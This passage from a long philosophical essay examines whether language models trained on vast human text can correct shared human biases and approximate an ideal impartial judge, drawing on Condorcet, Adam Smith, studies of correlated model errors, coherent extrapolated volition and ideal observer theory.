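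Those figures can also make the mean look far more precise than it is. Correlated judges resemble one another, so the expected variance among them is only s²(1 − r). With r = 0.3, a thousand judges have a spread of about 8.4 around their own mean. A statistician who assumed independence would divide 8.4 by the square root of 1,000 and report a standard error of about 0.26. The correct standard error is about twenty times as large, and it still leaves out b, which doesn't affect the spread.

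### When the majority is usually wrong

Under Condorcet's theorem, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right when each voter is more often wrong than right, because each extra pair of voters overturns more correct verdicts than wrong ones. If 101 voters are each right 40 per cent of the time, their majority is right only about 2 per cent of the time.

Few people are this unreliable about everything, so *Odds Law* lets reliability vary with the circumstances. Let S be what the voters have in common on a given question, and let p(S) be each voter's chance of being right given S. Once S is fixed, the voters' errors are independent. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the majority is wrong approaches the probability that p(S) is below one half. If shared circumstances lower p(S) but leave it above one half, the majority of a large enough group will still almost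 certainly be right.

For example, suppose villagers are each right 70 per cent of the time on four questions out of five, and a common misconception lowers this to 40 per cent on the fifth. Overall, each is right 64 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority of 101 villagers would be right more than 99 per cent of the time. Because they share the misconception, the majority is right only about 80 per cent of the time, which is still better than one villager. But the majority does worse than one villager on the questions that the misconception affects, where it is right 2 per cent of the time instead of 40 per cent.

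### How low temperature amplifies a common mistake

The chess models of Zhang and colleagues played better at low temperature because it removed blunders that few players had in common. Low temperature also makes a mistake more likely when most sources make it.

Suppose 60 per cent of sources make the same mistake and the other 40 per cent give the right answer. At T = 0.2, the exponent 1/T is 5. Raising the two probabilities to the fifth power gives about 0.078 and 0.010, so after rescaling the mistake has a probability of about 88 per cent. If only 40 per cent of sources make the mistake, its probability falls to about 12 per cent.

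| Temperature | Model's error rate if 60% of sources err | Model's error rate if 40% of sources err |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% |
| approaching 0 | 100% | 0% |

In the limit, a model trained on the first group always makes the mistake, although a source picked at random would be right 40 per cent of the time. A mistake can be the mode without a majority, for example if 30 per cent of sources make it, 25 per cent are right and the rest scatter across many other answers. Drawing many samples from the model at a temperature of 1 and taking the most common answer gives the same result, since this also finds the mode.

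### Infanticide in ancient Greece

Measuring b in a moral case requires already knowing the right answer. Adam Smith thought the answer was plain in one such case, the ancient Greek practice of abandoning unwanted newborns to hunger or wild animals. In Part V of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, in the chapter *Of the Influence of Custom and Fashion Upon Moral Sentiments*, he calls this murder. He reports that almost all the Greek states, including Athens, allowed it and that people there tolerated it "without blame or censure". According to Smith, Aristotle went further and thought magistrates ought often to encourage the practice, and Plato nowhere condemned it.

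If Smith is right about the history, Greek onlookers who were polled would have found no fault with the parents. Polling more people or giving philosophers extra weight would not have changed the result. Excluding everyone with a stake in the matter would not have changed it either, since most onlookers had nothing to gain from a stranger's decision about his child.

Smith also explains how so many people came to make the same error. He supposed that the practice began in extreme poverty, when a parent often couldn't feed both himself and a child, and he thought it more pardonable then. Later Greeks kept the custom for convenience. They had grown up with it and were too used to it to see how terrible it was. This shared upbringing gave them the same b in the formula.

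Smith answers the objection that he and his readers had simply grown up with a different custom by appealing to a reaction he expected everyone to share. Even an enemy in war pities an infant, and people think a conqueror who kills infants is exceptionally cruel. If the Greeks felt this too, their tolerance of abandonment conflicted with their other judgments, and a critic could have used the conflict to argue against the practice. The critic would have reasoned from the Greeks' own opinions to a verdict that few or none of them had given, so pooling their verdicts on abandonment would not have produced it.

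Smith wrote that moral feelings "may be warped" by custom but "cannot be entirely perverted", because a society whose ordinary conduct resembled infanticide could not survive. On his view, then, shared errors mostly concern particular practices. A pool of opinions could be sound in general but badly wrong about a few things, and those errors could still seriously harm the people they affect.

A modern corpus contains later condemnations of infanticide, including Smith's, so a model trained on it has an advantage over a poll of Athenians. This supports the hope, drawn from Hume's essay on taste, that readers in different centuries will correct one another. But later writers can correct only errors that somebody has recognized. A mistake that nearly everyone still makes would look the same in today's corpus as infanticide would in an Athenian one.

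### Why a corpus is not a poll

Even if all of humanity's errors did cancel out, a corpus gives some people much more influence than others. If errors are independent, and judge i has weight wᵢ with the weights adding up to 1, the variance of the weighted mean is s² times the sum of the squared weights. Suppose ten of a thousand villagers write half of all the text, in equal shares, and the other 990 write the rest in equal shares. The weighted mean is only about as precise as the mean of forty villagers with equal weights. It also moves towards whatever the ten prolific writers have in common, and adding more quiet villagers won't offset that while the ten still write half the text.

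Inequalities in language and internet access are the easiest to measure. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 93 per cent of the training data for GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, was in English. In 2020 and 2021, about 98 per cent of people in Northern Europe had internet access, against about 29 per cent in Africa. These figures are dated and describe an early model, but they still show how far a very large corpus can be from a representative sample of humanity.

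The linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors made this argument early, warning in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) that the size of a corpus doesn't guarantee its diversity. Abreu and colleagues, whose simulated sources did well when their errors were independent, cite that paper for the point that combining many people's views can sometimes strengthen the biases they share.

Copying makes this worse. If a hundred websites reprint one inaccurate press release, one person's mistake becomes a hundred perfectly correlated mistakes. Developers can remove identical copies, but paraphrases are harder to trace to a single source. Neuman lists duplication, filtering, and the prominence of certain professions and genres among the things that distort a corpus. He doesn't measure their effects, so his list is better evidence that distortion is likely than of how large it is.

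Filtering can remove text by people who might have disagreed. *Conflicts in Texts*, a survey by Liu and Roth (2025), describes research in which people labelling tweets were too ready to mark African American English as offensive. Models trained on their labels then disproportionately flagged tweets by Black authors. A developer who used such a model to clean a corpus would lose more of those authors' writing, and the remaining text would suggest more agreement than there was among the original writers.

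People who write little may appear mainly in other people's descriptions. Smith's chapter on custom, for example, discusses at length the peoples of North America and Africa, whom he calls savages and knew through travellers' reports. He credits enslaved Africans with a greatness of spirit that their owners could hardly conceive of, but he also asserts that all "savages" are too preoccupied with their own needs to pay much attention to anyone else's. A model trained on the chapter learns what a Scottish philosopher believed about these peoples. If fifty other books in its training data rely on the same travellers, they repeat and reinforce the travellers' errors.

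Johnson and colleagues looked for the effects of this imbalance by asking a 2021 version of GPT-3 to summarize texts from several countries. One summary presented Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty, a complaint more familiar in American politics. They chose a few texts with strong cultural commitments, so the study illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it was. Summaries of United Nations and UNESCO documents kept the original values better, possibly because negotiators from many countries had already agreed on the wording.

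A corpus in many languages doesn't necessarily solve this, because a model may not combine the views in each language into one. Liu and Roth note that models often answer the same question differently in different languages. A model can then keep opposing national biases and express each one when asked in the corresponding language.

Developers can weight the voices differently, but they need a reason for choosing one set of weights over another. Neuman asks whether voices should count according to population, expertise, vulnerability or past exclusion, and concludes that there is no neutral answer. A developer who counts the hired man's account ten times because the man has been ignored is making a judgment about fairness that the corpus was supposed to provide.

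### Errors that different models share

Measuring r for the moral errors of millions of writers would be hard, because nobody has an answer key. Comparing models on questions with known answers gives indirect evidence. Different companies train their models on large, overlapping collections of human text. If the writers' errors mostly cancelled out, two models would seldom make the same mistake.

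Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked wrong options at random. In another set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent at random. More accurate models had more of their errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

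Part of this agreement may be due to the questions. If one wrong option attracts three quarters of those who err, and the rest divide equally between the other two, two models that err independently will choose the same wrong answer about 59 per cent of the time. That makes the agreement less suspicious, but a wrong answer that tempts nearly everyone is still a shared error, which voting doesn't correct.

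Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, which involves judgment as well as knowledge. Each of twenty firms used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants received no interviews, compared with about 0.3 per cent if the rankings had been unrelated. But the firms were all filling the same job, and some rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable for it, so not all of this agreement was error.

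A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4 per cent, but models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

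Forecasts seem to show an even stronger correlation. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models from 2024 for probabilities on 568 questions whose outcomes were known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people in forecasting crowds. By the formula for effective numbers, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who always said something close to 50 per cent, for unrelated reasons, would have almost perfectly correlated errors. The models' reasoning therefore probably overlaps less than the 0.77 correlation suggests.

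Spiro also found that the models' biases resembled those human forecasters had before ChatGPT existed, with a correlation of 0.87 across subjects such as technology and economics. One would expect this if models inherited human errors, but the evidence is weak because it covers only five subjects and the resemblance disappeared in the later questions.

The results are better for the optimist where answers follow from careful reasoning. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of four models from different families was unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 difficult science questions and on none of 530 mathematics problems. The paper attributes four of the six to real shared mistakes. In one of them, all four models gave a chemical energy per mole, as chemists usually do, when the expected answer was per gram. Such an error need not involve bad reasoning, since all four models could calculate correctly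 from a convention that didn't apply. Unanimous error is a much stricter test than a wrong majority, so these low numbers don't contradict the Colombian ones.

None of these studies isolates the effect of the human sources. Models could also share errors because companies use similar architectures and post-training, or because some models learn from text that other models wrote. Still, the studies make it hard to assume that whatever models retain from a large pool of text must be correct.

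### Whether diversity solves the problem

One reply is that a more diverse pool has a lower r. This is true, but it is only a partial answer. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) cites research finding that human groups with less correlated judgments were more accurate, after controlling for individual accuracy. In the earlier example with a thousand judges, halving r from 0.3 to 0.15 reduces the standard deviation of the mean from about 5.5 to 3.9 and raises the effective number of judges from 3.3 to about 6.6.

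Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, found an effect of about this size among 38 models. They measured how differently each pair of models wrote by how much space a program saved when compressing their answers together. They also scored how often the pair gave the same wrong answers on ten other tests. A score of 0 meant the pair agreed no more than expected by chance, given each model's error rate and how tempting the wrong answers were to the remaining models. The most similar pairs scored 0.167, and the most different scored about half that, 0.086. Because the chance calculation already accounts for some of the shared error, the halving applies only to the rest.

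The type of diversity mattered too. When Tieman and Markou sorted the pairs by how much their answers differed in meaning, the scores at the two ends were nearly identical (0.141 and 0.139), so a varied set of opinions apparently doesn't guarantee varied mistakes.

Some questions are also hard for everyone. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested whether models could work out what their teammates understood, and found that copies of one model failed together far more often than independence would predict. The difficulty of the individual cases alone predicted 3.8 to 11.2 times as many joint failures as independence did. Mixing different models removed additional error specific to each model, but not the error due to difficulty.

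In the other route that Abreu and colleagues describe, shared misconceptions matter less if a model can rely on the sources that know a subject. This requires people who understand a subject to write more about it than people who don't. For two sources, the condition is that the difference in how well they answer and the difference in how much they write should tend to rise and fall together across questions. They tested this with sources that each knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts but wrote mostly about what they knew. With enough sources, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect. As they describe the experiment, however, the falsehoods were still random, so it didn't include a misconception shared by all the ignorant sources.

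This reply works well for topics like cryptography, where non-experts have little reason to write. In moral disputes, though, the people who write most may be those with the most at stake or the most leisure. The Greek philosophers Smith discusses had thought about ethics more than their neighbours had, yet he complains that they defended infanticide with far-fetched arguments about public utility.

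The more basic limit is that r and b are separate terms in the formula. Adding sources lowers b only if the new ones lack the shared bias or have the opposite one. Ten more villages would help with the flood if someone there knew about the sluice gate, but not if they also believed the mill owner's story.

### Biases that vary and biases that may not

Many biases differ from place to place, and these are the best candidates for cancelling out. Smith observed that manners which would seem like effeminate flattery in Russia would be thought rude at the French court, and that spending which would look miserly in a Polish nobleman would look extravagant in a citizen of Amsterdam. People in each country took the local habit for the proper mean, so writers from all four would be biased in several directions. National loyalty and religious attachment vary in much the same way and may also cancel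 out, provided that no country writes nearly all the text.

Smith thought that a nation's manners usually suited its circumstances. If he was right, the average of French and Russian politeness could be wrong in both countries.

Different loyalties can also produce a shared error about people who belong to none of the groups. Imagine a travelling family that camps near one village after another. Each village favours its own residents, and the villages may quarrel constantly, but when something goes missing they all suspect the travellers. If the family writes nothing, a corpus from fifty villages will contain fifty versions of the same accusation.

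Nearly all writers might share other biases because of what it takes to be a writer. There seem to be no measurements of how large these biases are, so the argument that they exist rests on who is missing from the text. People who couldn't read or write have left few accounts of their own, and writers may overrate things that matter to them, such as schooling, skill in argument and the freedom to publish. Animals have left no accounts at all. Some people argue passionately on their behalf, so a corpus does contain the case for them, but all of it was written by humans, who as a species eat animals. When a model samples at a low temperature, its answer can omit a minority's case entirely.

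People born after a corpus was collected are also missing from it. Old texts offset this a little, because later generations complain in writing about what earlier ones did to them. Many people also care about their descendants and write with them in mind. But suppose the village can build a cheap dam that will last a hundred years and then collapse, or an expensive one that will last a thousand. The farmer and the mill owner disagree about the flood, but both would save money on the cheap dam, and so would everyone else alive to write about it.

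## The case that a model can learn the ideal from its sources

On a third view, the sceptics are right that a corpus containing only verdicts, however large, would not move the villagers' figure of 60 towards 120. But people who write about a dispute usually give more than a figure. They give reasons, answer other people's reasons and sometimes admit that they were wrong. They also describe what a fair judge would do, even when they are not being fair themselves. A model that learns all this might apply it in a case where none of its sources did.

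### What people write besides verdicts

Suppose the village's papers include a letter in which the mill owner's apprentice mentions that the gate stayed shut all evening. A farming columnist values the lost crop at 120. The papers also record an old quarrel about a runaway cart, in which everyone agreed that a man who could have prevented the damage should pay for all of it. Neither the apprentice nor the columnist knows enough to conclude that the mill owner owes 120, and nobody has written it, but someone who read all three sources could work it out.

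Retractions are especially useful because they are idealization on a small scale. A villager who writes that 40 seemed plenty until he heard about the gate records his verdict before and after someone corrected his information. A model could learn from many such passages how people's verdicts tend to change as they find out more.

In *The Third Ambition*, Neuman and Coleman (2026) argue that models absorb how people justify themselves, enforce norms and disagree about morals. Neuman adds that a model learns both opinions and how claims relate to their rebuttals. But the record of people's reasons is as lopsided as the record of their judgments, and Neuman and Coleman note that it includes little from oral traditions.

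Some evidence suggests that a model can distinguish what people do from what they think they should do. In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 for the average amount of various things and, in separate conversations, for the ideal amount. It put the average number of lies a person tells in a week at 8.46 and the ideal at 0. For daily hours of television, the figures were 3.36 and 1.85. They then asked GPT-4 for the first number that came to mind. In 24 of 36 categories, this number fell on the ideal side of the average, which would happen about 3 per cent of the time if both sides were equally likely.

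That last result is weaker than it looks because more than three quarters of the first numbers were between 2 and 5, whatever the question. These numbers include 3.7 calories a day, which counts as a lean towards the ideal because the ideal (2,000) is below the average (2,400).

In a second, more convincing test, the researchers invented a hobby called "glubbing" and gave GPT-4 the glubbing hours of a hundred people, drawn from a distribution with a mean of 45. In one version the prompt described the hobby as healthy and gave better grades to longer hours, and in another it did the reverse. GPT-4 estimated the average about correctly either way, but its first number shifted towards the hours with better grades. So a model can represent a norm separately from a practice, and the norm can affect its answers. The researchers supplied the norm, though, so the test doesn't show whether the norms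 a model learns from its training text are good.

### Writers who know their subject

A model can outperform the people it learns from when they write most about what they know. Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection, and their condition for it with two writers has a short proof.

On a given question, let r₁ and r₂ be the two writers' chances of being right, and let g₁ and g₂ be their shares of the text on that question, so that g₁ + g₂ = 1. A model that reproduces the mixture at a temperature of 1 is right with probability g₁r₁ + g₂r₂. Subtracting r₁ leaves g₂(r₂ − r₁), and the average of this over all questions must be positive if the model is to beat the first writer. To beat the second writer, it needs a positive average for g₁(r₁ − r₂). Adding these two requirements gives the theorem:

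average of (r₁ − r₂)(g₁ − g₂) > 0.

Suppose an engineer and a lawyer write about mills. Each is right 90 per cent of the time in their own field and 30 per cent in the other's, and half the questions come from each field, so either of them alone is right 60 per cent of the time. If each writes 80 per cent of the text in their own field, the model is right with probability

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78.

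If they write equally everywhere, the sum is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60 and the model gains nothing, so the 18-point gain comes entirely from differences in who writes where.

Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee a gain. If the engineer knew more and wrote more than the lawyer about both subjects, the average would be positive, but adding the lawyer's text could only make the model worse than the engineer.

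In their experiment on selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the invented facts into 5,000 clusters to serve as possible areas of expertise. They varied how strictly the sources kept to what they knew. At the strictest setting, a source that knew nothing about a topic never wrote about it. At the loosest, it had a 20 per cent chance of writing down each fact that came up, and whatever it wrote was wrong. The model's accuracy improved consistently as the sources became stricter.

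The competent sources write more, so none of this requires a model to recognize competence. But in real text, the words before an answer also give clues about the writer. A passage that opens with flow rates and gate heights is probably by an engineer, and a model that has learned this will tend to continue it as an engineer would. Similarly, a prompt that begins "A judge with no tie to either man would say" might lead the model to answer like people who write carefully about such judges. The engineer's influence on the answer then depends on the wording of the question as well as its subject.

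### Writers who have something at stake

People write about what they stand to lose as well as what they know, and in moral disputes this can reverse the condition.

Replace the engineer and the lawyer with mill owners and farmers. Each group is right 90 per cent of the time about the other group's quarrels, in which it has no stake, and 30 per cent of the time about its own. If each group writes 80 per cent of the text about its own quarrels, the less reliable party dominates on every question. The sum becomes

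0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42,

so the model does worse than either group does overall.

Lowering the temperature would make the model give the right answer if the other 58 per cent were scattered over many wrong ones. But errors from self-interest don't scatter much, because mill owners who are wrong about what mills owe nearly always say too little. In this example, if they all give the same low figure and the less reliable party writes more than two thirds of the text, a model at a temperature near zero will output that figure every time.

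Selection could work for the facts of a dispute and fail for the verdict, because having a stake in a matter often makes people better informed about it and worse at judging it. Nobody knows the farmer's losses better than the farmer, and the mill owner knows about the gate, though he has no reason to write it down.

Some people, such as judges and historians, also write a great deal about disputes in which they have no stake. Whether their writing outweighs that of the interested parties depends on the question. Neuman says that affluent and well-connected groups produce and preserve more documents, which is a reason to doubt that it does in disputes involving those groups. The experiment doesn't test this, because its simulated sources had nothing to gain from any of the facts.

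### Combining what different people know

The apprentice's letter and the farming column would be useful in a different way, which Abreu and colleagues call skill generalization. In this case, different sources contain parts of the answer, but none contains all of it.

The researchers tested this with questions that join two facts. One source might know who wrote a film, and another might know what award that writer received. The model has to name the award the film's writer received. They trained a one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 on six million paragraphs of single facts. They added 80,000 sentences that joined two facts known to the same source, to teach the model the form of such questions. Then they asked it to join facts known to different sources.

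| Method | Correct answers to questions that join facts from different sources |
|---|---|
| Shortcuts, such as guessing the most common answer | 20% |
| Standard training | 34% |
| Single facts reworded in several ways | 37% |
| Model writes the intermediate step before answering | over 60% |

The model got nearly all the single facts right, so most of its mistakes came from failing to combine them. Writing out the intermediate step helped most. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the task back into selection, because each half of the answer was in some source.

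They also explain why a model might join facts. If ten facts lead to a person and ten lead away from him, those 20 facts yield 100 combinations. When the training text contains enough of these combinations, storing the single facts plus a rule for joining them is simpler than memorizing every combination. A learner biased towards simple solutions will learn the rule, which also works for combinations nobody has stated. This argument is about an idealized learner, and the 34 per cent result suggests that the real model only partly behaved like one.

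This route does get around the limit on mixtures, since there are no answers to mix when no source has ever answered the question.

Several people in the village's papers say 60, so a model trained on those papers would have to derive 120 despite their answers. Writing out the steps would probably help, because 120 is a more likely continuation after a sentence about the shut gate and another about who pays for preventable damage. But the experiment on combining facts didn't test this, because its sources contained no false statements and nobody had written a wrong answer to the test questions.

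Moral principles are also harder to combine than facts about films. The principle from the cart quarrel may have exceptions, such as when paying in full would ruin the mill owner, and it may conflict with another principle. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework leaves out what they call skill discovery. A moral idea that is not a combination of existing ones would presumably need something like it.

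### Coherent extrapolated volition

A designer could make idealization an explicit procedure instead of hoping that prediction will produce an ideal judgment as a by-product. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed such a procedure in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* for setting the goals of a future AI far more intelligent than people. He didn't want programmers to write their own morality into the AI, or the AI to simply carry out what people currently ask for.

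Yudkowsky's first example is a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, though the diamond is in box B. Fred decides on box A, but what Yudkowsky calls Fred's volition is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

To find humanity's volition, the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, and were more like the people they wish they were. For example, if Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it, the AI would disregard that wish. The AI would also assume that people had developed further in one another's company, because their values depend partly on arguing with others.

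The AI would combine the results only after that, and not by majority vote. A weak and confused preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10 per cent. Where people's extrapolated wishes diverged, the AI would leave the options open. If the whole extrapolation became too chaotic, the AI would stop or call a programmer.

Yudkowsky's later post *What I Think, If Not Why* puts this in terms of reflective equilibrium, Rawls's name for the state people reach by adjusting their principles and their judgments about cases until the two no longer conflict. The AI would "superpose the possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species" and look for whatever had the most coherent support. It would therefore idealize people's views before pooling them, which in the village means telling everybody about the gate before taking the mean.

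Yudkowsky also distinguishes extrapolations by distance. The person would readily agree with a short one once somebody explained it, as Fred would about the boxes, but would find the result of a long one incomprehensible. This distinction is a fair guide to what a language model could learn from text. A corpus contains many people who changed their minds after learning one more fact, and some who came to be ashamed of an old hatred, but nobody who has thought about ethics for a thousand years. Yet Yudkowsky hoped the procedure would go far enough to reveal which of our ordinary practices will one day look as bad as slavery, and text has the fewest examples of extrapolation over such distances.

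The essay does not provide a design for the procedure, and Yudkowsky calls the extrapolation step "something complicated". He added a note that the text had gone out of date within two days. He also meant the procedure only as a starting point, which people's extrapolated wishes could replace with something better.

Later writers have mostly kept the aim of correcting people's present wishes but doubted that the procedure can do it. A forum post, *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to be chief with a computer scientist who wants to settle a question about a mathematical game. If extrapolating their wishes gives different results, the outcome depends on whose wishes the AI starts from. Yudkowsky had conceded something similar about Fred, who would probably design different AIs if his education went slightly differently. Whether idealized judges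 would agree is disputed. *Positive Alignment* (2026) therefore does not assume that human flourishing has a single coherent endpoint, and plans for many actors with different goals.

*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that Yudkowsky's standard of correctness is still what people would want, so nobody can check a result without first solving the whole extrapolation problem. It proposes a minimum of accuracy, competence, honesty and predictable rules, arguing that almost any set of goals needs them. Developers can already test accuracy and competence against outside facts. If idealized people would approve of some well-meant deception, Yudkowsky's AI would deceive, but an AI bound by the minimum would not.

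The objection in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) applies more directly to language models. The paper argues that unstructured text represents values poorly because it doesn't separate lasting values from passing preferences or other signals. A villager's angry letter and his settled view of what neighbours owe each other both reach the model as text. The paper recommends that AI systems use structured descriptions of values, which somebody would have to draw up.

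### The artificial moral advisor

A more modest proposal idealizes one person at a time. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, describe software modelled on Firth's ideal observer. It would be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but it would work from its user's values. Someone who cares about animals but picks eggs by the picture on the box would learn which eggs she would have chosen with more time and better information. As in the example of Fred's diamond, the software would extrapolate only a short way from what she already wants, and it would not pool her values with other people's.

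Giubilini and Savulescu call the advisor quasi-relativist. When it tells a user that she ought to do something, the full meaning is that she ought to do it if these are her principles. It needs fewer facts than Firth's observer because her values determine which facts are relevant. If she can't state her values, the advisor can ask her about particular cases and infer them from her answers. A panel of experts would set limits, such as never recommending theft, and within those limits there could be Catholic, utilitarian and other versions.

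The advisor therefore corrects ignorance and inconsistency more readily than partiality. If the farmer's sister told it that family comes first, it would still tell her about the gate, but it would accept her loyalty as one of her values, because it is impartial only until its user instructs it otherwise.

Giubilini and Savulescu admit that this creates a bootstrapping problem, because the user judges the advice by the same criteria she gave the software. They answer that the advice will sometimes surprise her. A utilitarian who learns that her principles require her to give away most of her income may decide to give a third of it, or decide that she is not a utilitarian after all. Either decision moves her closer to reflective equilibrium.

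They wrote before chatbots became common, and their examples are restaurant apps and IBM's Watson. Language models have since made such an advisor look more practical, and *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* attempts to build one from several models. Giubilini and co-authors now suggest personalizing a language model so that it relies neither on preset values nor on what users can discover by introspection, though they are unsure whether this is feasible. *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (Lang, 2025) considers the danger that such an advisor could secretly carry someone else's values. Lang's blueprint would forbid this, but he concedes that it would be hard to verify whether companies or states complied.

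Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, in *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, worry that people who merely follow advice get no practice in moral reasoning and are no better off when the advisor is unavailable. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) gives this worry some basis, since its findings match its title.

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai compare telling somebody that it is raining, which makes her belief depend on your reliability, with pointing at the window. They want advisors to direct people to what they can see for themselves, mainly by asking questions. A blended model can be useful in this way even if it isn't an ideal judge. If it draws a villager's attention to the apprentice's letter, he can check the letter himself, however the model came to mention it.

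### An average of ideals

The main objection to this position is that a language model may have learned an average of people's ideals. To judge "as an impartial person would", the model needs some notion of what an impartial person is like, and it learns that notion largely from what people have written about impartiality. If those writers share errors about what impartiality requires, the model's ideal may contain the same errors.

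Suppose ten villagers describe a fair judge. All ten write that he takes no bribes and hears both sides, and seven add that he gives more weight to a landowner's word. A model at a low temperature will then describe a judge who takes no bribes, hears both sides and favours landowners, because the arithmetic of mixtures applies to descriptions as well as to sums of money.

Neuman raises this possibility about current models. Their appeals to rights, inclusion and tolerance may express cosmopolitan liberalism. He grants that these values may be defensible, but calling them unbiased would make one historical morality the standard for judging all others.

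Some of the ideals Sivaprasad and colleagues collected do look more like repeated advice than considered judgment. GPT-4's ideal number of lies was zero, which is what people recommend, although many would defend a polite lie if asked. Its ideal for carbohydrates was 139.5 servings a day, presumably because dietary advice often gives the amount in grams.

The best reply is that even an average of people's ideals differs from an average of their verdicts. People usually state their standards in general terms, before they know who will bear the burden, and then fall short of them in particular cases. All five villagers might agree that a fair judge hears everyone who lost something in the flood, yet none of them asked the hired man about his wages. They fell short of their own shared standard, and a model that learned and applied it would look for the man's account. Smith argued against infanticide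 in the same way, by setting pity against custom.

Some research suggests that removing conflicts of this kind improves judgment. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) turns reflective equilibrium into a procedure for language models and links it in theory and in experiments to greater accuracy and truthfulness. This is encouraging for questions with known answers, but the link is harder to establish for moral questions.

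I think the reply succeeds against errors in applying a standard and is much weaker against errors in the standard itself.

Consistency alone doesn't determine which side of a conflict should change. Villagers who notice that they never listen to the travelling family could remove the contradiction by starting to listen, or by deciding that "everyone" means everyone who lives in the village. Smith could say how the Greeks should have resolved their conflict only because he trusted the pity more than the custom.

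A standard may also leave unclear whom it covers. A rule about hearing everyone who stands to lose literally includes the people who will live below the cheap dam when it collapses in a hundred years, but the villagers who wrote the rule may have been thinking only of their neighbours. If a model applies the rule literally, it is hard to say whether it has followed the villagers' standard or replaced it with a better one. Animals are even less likely to be covered, because most descriptions of a fair judge mention only people.

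Someone also has to make the model compare its judgments with the standard it can describe. Otherwise it can describe a fair judge in one conversation and repeat the village's accusation against the travellers in another. Abreu and colleagues saw a gain from writing out the intermediate step, which suggests asking the model to state the standard before it gives a verdict. Developers can also build this step into the written principles they use in training.

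Existing tests would often fail to detect that a model had learned the ideal. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models, and found that the evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgments about carefully chosen scenarios. If the villagers' verdicts were the answer key, a model that had worked out 120 would fail such a test because the expected answer would be 60.

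## The case against taking an ideal observer as the target

The mill example assumes that every informed judge with no stake in the flood would name the same figure, 120. Some critics argue that two such judges could name different figures, in which case "what an ideal judge would say" would not give a single answer to aim at. Others doubt that such a judge is possible, object to how he would weigh one person's loss against another's gain, or distrust the people who claim to speak for him.

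### Ideal judges who disagree

The American philosopher Richard Brandt was a friendly critic of Firth's definition. In 1955 he listed its merits, including that it explains why we value advice from knowledgeable, impartial and consistent people (quoted in Kawall, *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, 2006). But he doubted that the traits Firth listed determine how an observer would react. He cited research by ethnologists and psychologists, which he took to show that people from different cultures might know the same facts, have equally little at stake and still approve of different things (Jaśtal, *Teoria idealnego obserwatora a problem relatywizmu*, 2007).

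Much of the room for disagreement comes from the last item on Firth's list, that the observer is otherwise normal, because normal people differ in temperament. Jaśtal discusses the fear of death and suffering, an example from the philosopher W. Galewicz. An observer who felt no such fear would hardly be human, but nobody can say how much fear is right without deciding how much suffering is worth enduring to stay alive, which is already an ethical question. Something similar could happen at the mill. Two observers know all about the gate, and neither has any tie to the owner or the farmer, but the one who dreads financial ruin more says 90 and the other says 120.

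Firth's definition makes an act right only if *every* ideal observer would react to it in the same way. If one ideal observer concludes that the owner owes exactly 90 and another concludes that he owes exactly 120, both claims are false by this definition. The claim that he owes at least 90 can still be true, because both observers would agree with it.

Firth answered that once people share the listed traits of full knowledge, impartiality and the ability to enter into others' feelings, their other morally relevant differences will disappear too, including differences in how they fear pain. He added that no ethnological study could prove him wrong. Such a study would have to show that ignorance, self-interest and failures of understanding are not enough to explain the moral disagreements we observe, and no actual society is free of all three.

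The answer is hard to refute, but the lack of evidence also counts against Firth, because if no study of real people can show that ideal observers would disagree, none can show that they would agree. Jaśtal concludes that Firth assumed absolutism instead of deriving it from his analysis. Brandt thought that in practice a person who applies the definition can only ask "How would I react if I were an ideal observer?", which makes the result depend on the speaker again, as Firth had wanted to avoid. Firth's defence was that people use moral words as if the answer didn't depend on who is speaking. That is good evidence of what people mean, but it doesn't show that there is a single answer, just as the villagers can sincerely talk about "the tallest man in the village" when two men are equally tall.

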